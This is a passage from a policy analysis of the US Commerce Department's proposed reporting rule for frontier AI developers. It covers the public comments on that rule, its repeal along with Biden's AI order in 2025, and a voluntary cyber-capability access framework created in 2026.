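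The three trade associations did not make that claim. SIIA recognized BIS's responsibilities under the order and the Defense Production Act, and CCIA said it was commenting to support BIS's efforts to make models safe and reliable. The Chamber did not discuss the legal basis. These comments are only weak evidence that the associations thought the rule lawful, because an association that expects a rule to take effect may prefer to negotiate its terms. NetChoice, another technology trade association, had called the requirement illegal in January.

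The associations' position was close to that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked for changes without opposing mandatory reporting in principle. CCIA and SIIA also took up a proposal from the leading developers and asked BIS to follow the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had agreed on principles for counting the operations used in training. BIS had specified only that a multiplication followed by an addition should count as two operations, so two companies using different methods could have placed similar models on opposite sides of the threshold. Adopting a common method would have required little of BIS.

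The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, wanted Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation also thought the decision belonged to Congress, but it wanted no reporting in the meantime. The center also advised BIS to mention critical infrastructure in its explanation, which was good legal advice because BIS had left out that part of the Act's definition.

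Some requests would have changed the legal argument in other ways. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defense. Mozilla suggested asking about training data and the results of bias tests to inform wider policy on AI's effects on society. Those subjects are much harder to connect to defense, so adding them would have strengthened the foundation's case.

### How often to report

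The Chamber asked for annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA said quarterly reports would also burden BIS, whose staff would have to review large amounts of information quickly.

A less frequent schedule would have given the government less warning. With quarterly notices covering the next six months, BIS would have heard about many planned training runs twice before they began. Notices every six months would have covered each period once. Annual notices would have left half of every year uncovered unless companies also had to report plans further ahead, which the Chamber did not propose.

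Even under the quarterly schedule, a company that decided on 16 April to start an unplanned 90-day training run would not have to notify BIS until 15 July, the day the run ended. MIRI worried that companies might begin risky runs just after filing a report, so it wanted them to notify BIS of unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. Chaudhry wanted the same one-week limit for dangerous abilities that a company would not reasonably have expected from its planned work.

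MIRI preferred the quarterly schedule and expected that companies might one day have to report more often as AI progress accelerated. It thought that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient, so its position was close to that of the trade associations CCIA and SIIA, which asked for reports twice a year. That schedule, with quick notice of unplanned training runs, would have met the associations' request and addressed MIRI's main concern.

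CCIA's request for 60 days to answer BIS's questions also had some basis in the proposal. The proposal let a company ask for more time to clarify an answer but offered no extension for the original answers, which would take much more work.

All three associations asked whether a company had to keep reporting on a computing cluster it had already reported. BIS had partly answered this in its explanation of the rule, promising that companies with no changes could send a simple notice saying so. The binding text omitted this promise and provided only for a statement that a company had no covered activities, which might not suit a company still running a reported cluster. Adding the promise to the binding text would have saved work without depriving BIS of information.

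Mozilla also found the word "planned" ambiguous. A startup might discuss a large training run long before it had the money or the chips, and BIS did not explain when such an idea became a plan the startup had to report. A cautious company might report every proposal, while another might wait until it had signed a contract for computing power. A definition would have helped both and kept BIS from receiving notices about projects that never happened.

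SIIA's claim that the schedule could particularly burden startups is less convincing, because it gave no example of a startup near the threshold.

### Keeping the reports secret

Supporters and critics of the rule largely agreed that the quarterly notices needed better security. BIS wanted companies to email them, a year after hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's account. METR asked BIS to publish an encryption key so that only its staff could read the notices, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA recommended a secure website like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses to collect statements from software suppliers. SIIA also warned that encrypting an attachment does little good if the company emails the password to the same inbox.

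The proposal required email only for the notices. When BIS sent its questions, it would decide how companies should submit their detailed answers, which would contain the most sensitive information. Companies had no way of knowing whether it would choose a secure system. The notices alone could have revealed a training run to a rival or a foreign government months before it began, so the commenters had good reason to object to email.

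The trade associations also wanted the reports to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. BIS had already promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705. That probably made the reports hard to obtain through such a request, but BIS could easily have added an explicit statement.

MIRI suggested that BIS guard new training methods and the location of model weights most closely, share test results with specific agencies or trusted partners, and release information that posed minimal risk. This would have partly answered the complaint that officials would collect information and never explain what they did with it. MIRI also insisted that the sensitivity of the information did not excuse weak oversight.

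SIIA and CCIA proposed that BIS collect less data, a simpler way to limit the damage from a leak. Chaudhry wanted BIS to have the raw data from red-team tests because averages can hide a rare but dangerous result, such as a single success by a model that usually fails to help with a biological weapon. But a collection of successful attempts would also be very useful to a thief. SIIA also warned that too much data could overwhelm BIS. Chaudhry's second choice, the range and distribution of the results, would have avoided much of this problem.

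### Computing power and open-source projects

The Center for Data Innovation objected to using computing power to decide who had to report. It argued that some models trained with a lot of computing power are harmless, while more efficient ones may be dangerous. It preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, in line with draft guidance NIST published in July 2024.

The center described the problem correctly, but its solution would have deprived BIS of early warning, because a company can estimate the number of operations before it trains a model but can measure the model's performance only afterwards. Developers of smaller models would also have had to run tests to find out whether the rule applied to them, which could have brought in more of the open-source projects that the center wanted to protect.

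MIRI agreed that computing power is an imperfect measure but thought that no better one was available. It noted that developers can improve a model after training, or let it use more computing power when it answers, without coming closer to the threshold. It also cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about an eighth of the computing power.

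Mozilla and MIRI both wanted BIS to update the thresholds regularly, but for different reasons. Mozilla asked for a review at least every six months to keep BIS focused on the most advanced models and avoid covering more developers than necessary. MIRI thought the thresholds might have to be lowered, which would cover more developers.

The open-source comments also raised the question of who had to report. Mozilla described an American programmer who contributes in their free time to a large project that later passes the threshold. The programmer might not know who started the project or what its plans were. The Center for Data Innovation added that nobody may clearly own or possess a model that many people developed together.

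The rule applied to whoever conducted the training run, so a volunteer who only wrote some of the code would probably have had no duty to report. A run required tens of thousands of chips, and the organization that provided them would usually have been easy to find. It was harder to tell who would have to report when several organizations carried out a run together, because BIS did not specify which of them was responsible. Neither group named a project in this position, so their request addressed a real gap in the wording but not a burden that anyone was known to face. Hugging Face (2024), an AI company that hosts open-weight models, also filed a comment.

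### Supporters who wanted stronger reporting

Some of the supporters' requests would have made the rule clearer for companies. BIS had named four kinds of dangerous test results in its explanation of the rule, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself, but had left them out of the binding text, and METR asked for them to be included. METR also asked BIS to correct a phrase about measures "to improve performance" on red-team tests. If a test measures how well a model helps someone plan a biological attack, better performance makes the model more dangerous.

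METR listed specific tests that BIS could ask about, such as 40 professional-level hacking challenges and studies comparing how well people do dangerous tasks with and without a model's help. Standard tests would have made companies' reports easier to compare. SIIA warned that such benchmarks were imperfect and would change, and it wanted room for open-ended answers. METR also expected newer tests to replace the ones on its list, so BIS could have asked for both standard test results and open-ended answers.

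Other requests would have turned the survey into a system of supervision. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS if they thought their company's report was misleading. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a similar channel that would also be open to third parties. A staff channel would have let officials check what companies told them, which the proposed rule otherwise gave them no way to do. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, also asked BIS to strengthen the rule.

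Chaudhry also wanted a national registry of large clusters of advanced chips, with chipmakers reporting large purchases. He proposed using the order's networking limit instead of BIS's higher one, so the registry would have included clusters that the rule left out. He suggested that features built into the chips could eventually confirm their location and use, and that the same technology could support revocable licenses.

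MIRI wanted BIS to ask how operators would shut down a computing cluster in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting off the electricity took three hours. It also said the information might be crucial to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development".

That is close to what the attorneys general and Andreessen Horowitz feared, namely that reporting would lead to control. BIS had proposed no such controls, but the comments show that some of the rule's supporters did see reporting as a step toward stronger measures.

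### What became of the rule

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025. It does not appear to have issued one since, or to have formally withdrawn the proposal. A proposed rule has no legal force, so no company had to file a quarterly notice, and BIS never had to choose between the trade associations' requests and those of the safety groups.

When Trump revoked the AI order, BIS lost its instruction to collect AI safety reports but kept its general power to send surveys. BIS had also based the rule on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 executive order that gave the Commerce Department its powers to survey industry, and both remained in force. If BIS had finished the rule in time for the next quarterly date, the first notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the AI order ended.

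## The Republican platform pledge and the repeal of the order

In December 2023, nine months before BIS proposed its reporting rule, Donald Trump promised at a rally to cancel the 2023 AI order. The Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement ended with it. Trump and his party complained of political bias and government control, but neither the platform's passage on AI nor the orders Trump signed that January mention the Defense Production Act.

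### The promise in Iowa

Trump made the promise in Cedar Rapids on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, while campaigning for Iowa's Republican caucuses. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023) describes the speech as a "meandering address" in which he urged his supporters to vote, attacked Biden and mocked his Republican rivals.

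The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quoted Trump as saying, "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order". He also said he would "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day.

To justify revoking the order, Trump claimed that Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had "admitted" that the government was "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order*. The Washington Examiner reported the claim but cited no such admission. It mentioned only that Mayorkas thought AI was on the "right path" to dealing with its risks, including misinformation, and that the government was funding iVerify, a UN-backed program that helps developing countries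 identify false claims. Neither fact shows that officials were using AI to censor Americans, and neither concerns safety reports.

Trump's two promises also required different measures. Social media companies use AI to moderate posts, and they could keep doing so after he canceled Biden's order.

### The platform of July 2024

The Republican Party (2024) devoted two sentences of its platform, 37 words in all, to AI. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development, and said it supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The passage comes between cryptocurrency and space travel in a chapter on the economy. AI is not among the twenty promises listed at the front of the document. AI was not yet a top concern for voters, according to Fortune (2024), which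 may explain the brevity.

The platform's passage on AI does not call the order illegal, though the Republican attorneys general and Nancy Mace had made that case months earlier. The platform does make a legal accusation in the passage just before, which describes the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency as an "unlawful and unAmerican" crackdown. The Republican National Committee did not explain why it wanted to repeal the order or what AI policies it supported, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024).

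Press accounts differ on how and when the party adopted the platform. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, the committee's executive committee voted for it on 8 July 2024 and the delegates adopted it at the convention on 15 July. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* (2024) says the platform committee approved it. TIME dates the adoption to 8 June, a month too early.

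Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, seven months after the Iowa rally, so their endorsement cannot explain his original promise. Investors may have helped persuade him to keep the promise. TIME reported that in December 2023 Horowitz criticized efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" and said his firm would support candidates who shared its views. (The order's reporting threshold was measured in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations.) In June 2024, Trump said on a podcast that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million for his campaign. The donations gave him a reason to keep the promise, but they do not show that donors influenced the wording of the platform.

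### The free-speech argument

Republicans had linked the order to censorship before the platform vote. In February 2024, the state attorneys general warned that officials could use it against speech they considered "disinformation". In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, that the Biden administration was pressing AI companies to build its views on misinformation and bias into their models, and that AI regulation would give officials leverage over those companies. The report came too late to influence the platform, but it sets out the argument more fully than the platform does.

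The worry is reasonable, because many people get information from a few companies' models, and an official who could influence those models would affect what all those people read. The question is whether Biden's order gave officials that influence.

Section 4.2(a), the reporting requirement, offers little support for the claim. It dealt with dangerous capabilities and did not regulate what companies' models could say. It came closest to political speech in requiring companies to report tests on influencing "real or virtual events."

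The critics have a better argument in the order's definition of red-team testing, which lists "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers might look for. Companies would eventually have had to report the results of tests that followed NIST's guidance, so NIST could have brought tests for bias into the reports. Mozilla asked BIS to collect such results. Companies could still have left their models unchanged, but they might have changed them to avoid trouble with officials. BIS kept companies' answers confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether officials ever applied such pressure.

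The charge of left-wing ideas fits other parts of the order much better. Biden told federal agencies to prevent discrimination by automated systems in areas such as criminal justice, public benefits, housing and hiring. According to Defense One, the order had already led to guidance on the government's use of AI and a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. The order did little on content moderation beyond promoting watermarks and standards for AI-generated material.

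Most of these provisions concerned how organizations use AI. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. But the platform accused Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on the *development* of AI. The reporting requirement was the part of the order that placed direct duties on developers, and it dealt with security. The platform's single sentence therefore combines two complaints that apply to different parts of the order.

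Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on the order at the White House, told TIME that it should worry every American if the Trump campaign thought the order's national security safeguards were "radical liberal ideas". He was defending his own work, but the text of section 4.2(a) supports his description of the safeguards as national security measures.

### Reactions to the pledge

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had testified against the order in March, called the pledge an "unsurprising response" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone. He told Nextgov/FCW, in an article carried by Defense One, that the order had "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum" for a law. In R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he added that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree".

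The order quickly became a partisan target, as the Iowa rally shows, but it is less clear that Biden derailed a law by signing it. Despite the bipartisan momentum, Congress had not passed an AI safety law before then. Some of the cooperation also continued, and Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and their colleagues released their bipartisan framework six months after the signing. By July 2024 there were more than 80 AI bills in Congress, according to TIME, and none seemed likely to pass soon.

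Voters were less divided than politicians. Ipsos polling in the fall of 2023 found that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, including tests to make sure AI systems are safe. Only 39% of Republicans supported its policies on skilled immigration. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. These polls suggest that Republican voters had no general objection to safety testing, but they are weak evidence of whether voters wanted the president to demand test results under the Defense Production Act.

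Divyansh Kaushik, by then at American Policy Ventures, worried most about the information the government would lose. He told Nextgov/FCW that the order mostly gathered information and created few regulatory burdens. Without that information, he said, officials and lawmakers would not know enough to design good rules or laws. His argument should also appeal to people who, like Thierer, wanted Congress to decide, since Congress would need to understand the models before writing a law about them.

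An anonymous source at a technology trade association told Nextgov/FCW that repeal would probably have an "inconsequential" impact because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. The exception was the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act. If the source was right, the repeal promised in the platform would mainly end this reporting requirement, which the platform's short passage on AI does not mention.

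Other critics of the pledge cared more about the rest of the order. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told TIME that repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero". David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that agencies would be "flying blind" if they stopped testing their own systems for bias.

Carl Szabo of NetChoice welcomed the pledge and said the order created complex burdens for small businesses trying to enter the market. Nearly all such businesses, however, fell below the reporting threshold. TIME suggested that repeal might not affect national security immediately, because most leading AI companies had voluntarily agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety testing information with governments. Companies can abandon that commitment without breaking the law, whereas violating section 705 can bring fines and prison sentences.

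### The draft order by Trump's allies

Trump's allies were drafting a replacement order in July 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The draft, which the newspaper saw, called for "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and the creation of "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

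The document was real but was not official policy. A person familiar with the matter said employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute replied that the draft did not represent its official position and that the institute did not coordinate with any candidate. The Trump campaign sent the newspaper a link to a 2023 statement saying that only Trump or an authorized member of his campaign could announce policy.

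The draft shows that some of Trump's allies wanted AI models evaluated and objected mainly to the government doing it. Their objection was narrower than the platform's, which was to the whole order. The newspaper's excerpts do not show whether companies would have had to cooperate with the new agencies or share results with the government. In his first week, Trump ordered the review of existing policies but did not create the industry-led agencies.

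### The revocation in January 2025

After Trump won the election, Thierer told The Washington Times (2024) that he "fully expects" Trump to repeal and replace the order. Trump did so in two steps, which the White House confused with each other.

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January, revoked 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order was 59th on the list, between orders on vaccination requirements for federal workers and sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but gave no reason specific to AI. He also told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

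Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required three senior advisers to find any action taken under Biden's order that might conflict with a new policy of maintaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. Until they finished, they had to offer companies every available exemption. Trump also asked for a national AI action plan within 180 days.

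A White House fact sheet published that day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), states that the second order revoked Biden's, but the second order itself refers to Biden's as already "revoked". In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March, included in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the order of 20 January had revoked Biden's order.

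Trump had to write to the Speaker because Biden's AI order had also changed an earlier order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. He told the Speaker that the emergency, which supported the rules for cloud companies with foreign customers, remained in effect. Biden had therefore relied on a declared emergency for the cloud rules, but not for the reporting requirement.

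The fact sheet comes closest to giving a reason for ending the reports. It accuses Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" and "onerous and unnecessary government control". It doesn't name a specific requirement or estimate any costs.

### What happened to the reporting requirement

The presidential instruction for Commerce to collect the reports ended on 20 January. *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* (2025), a note by the law firm Taft, listed the duty to share safety test results first among the order's provisions. It also said that companies had to share the results before releasing a model to the public, but section 4.2(a) sets no such deadline.

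Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies froze their work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation. He called the second order a "placeholder" until the administration developed a full strategy.

Neither of Trump's orders mentions the January 2024 survey or the information that companies had already submitted. BIS does not appear to have announced what it did with either. The survey was an action under Biden's order, so the review covered it. BIS had not yet finalized its proposed rule requiring quarterly reports.

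The reports were easy to end because no final rule required them. As Kaushik had pointed out in July 2024, an agency must go through a new rulemaking to undo a final rule. The rule against discrimination in health programs was final, so revoking Biden's order did not automatically remove it. The repeal therefore affected a security measure soonest, while a rule much closer to the platform's complaint about left-wing ideas would take further work to undo.

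### Why the administration returned to the issue in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Such a model can help defenders repair software but could also help attackers break into it. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had covered this kind of ability.

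Officials then spent months debating whether to examine new models before release. Mondaq's legal analysis (2026) described a dispute, with "several abrupt reversals", between people worried about national security and people worried about regulation. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft would have given the government access to models for 90 days before wider release. Industry representatives argued that the 90-day period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

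The administration may also have considered making participation mandatory, though the evidence is thin. Tom's Hardware, relying on other reports, stated that an early, unsigned draft would have done so. But Mondaq called the cut from 90 days to 30 the most significant change in the final version, and if the previous draft had been mandatory, removing that requirement would probably have been a bigger change. If a mandatory version existed, officials had probably dropped it before May.

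### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), he praised his administration for removing the "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, but wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

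Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It was to work as follows:

- The agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
- A developer can ask whether its model passes the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
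- The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses early.

| | Biden's reporting requirement | Trump's June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
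| Models covered | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| What the government receives | Reports and test results | Access to the model |
| When | From the planning of a model onward | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
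| Power to block a release | None | None |

Biden's requirement was harder to avoid than the 2026 framework and covered more dangers. It would also have given the government earlier warning, because companies had to report their plans for training a model. Under the 2026 framework, the government asks for something more sensitive. In 2024, Jennifer Huddleston wrongly told Congress that Biden's order made developers submit to government-run tests. Trump's order comes closer to doing that, although developers can decline.

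In section 3(c) of his order, Trump stated that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This addresses the fear that critics of Biden's order expressed most often, that reporting would become a permission system. Biden's order contained no such statement, though he could have added one without giving up much, since section 4.2(a) created no licenses. Trump's disclaimer does not rule out compulsory reporting, because a duty to give the government information is not a license, a preclearance or a permit. It also applies only to that section of his order, so it does not prevent Congress or a later president from taking a different approach.

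### How voluntary is the framework?

Developers can legally refuse to take part, but Mondaq thought participation might become nearly compulsory in practice, because companies that stayed out could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Thierer's 2024 warning that officials could informally pressure developers under Biden's order also applies here.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thought the government's role in choosing partners could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its technology, which barred defense contractors from using the technology. Anthropic had sued to overturn the label, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the order.

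The attorneys general had accused Biden of creating a "gatekeeping function" and a "governmental black box". Both phrases describe the 2026 framework better than they described section 4.2(a). Under it, officials help decide who receives a model early, and a company cannot look up the threshold that determines whether its model is covered. Officials have a security reason for keeping the threshold secret, since publishing it could show attackers which capabilities the government fears most.

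In October 2026, Mingyan Liu made a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu objected that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. Liu also objected that companies do not know what makes a partner "trusted". Liu recommended that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners and that the standards be assessed by federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu acknowledged that adding the centers would take more time and resources but considered this manageable.
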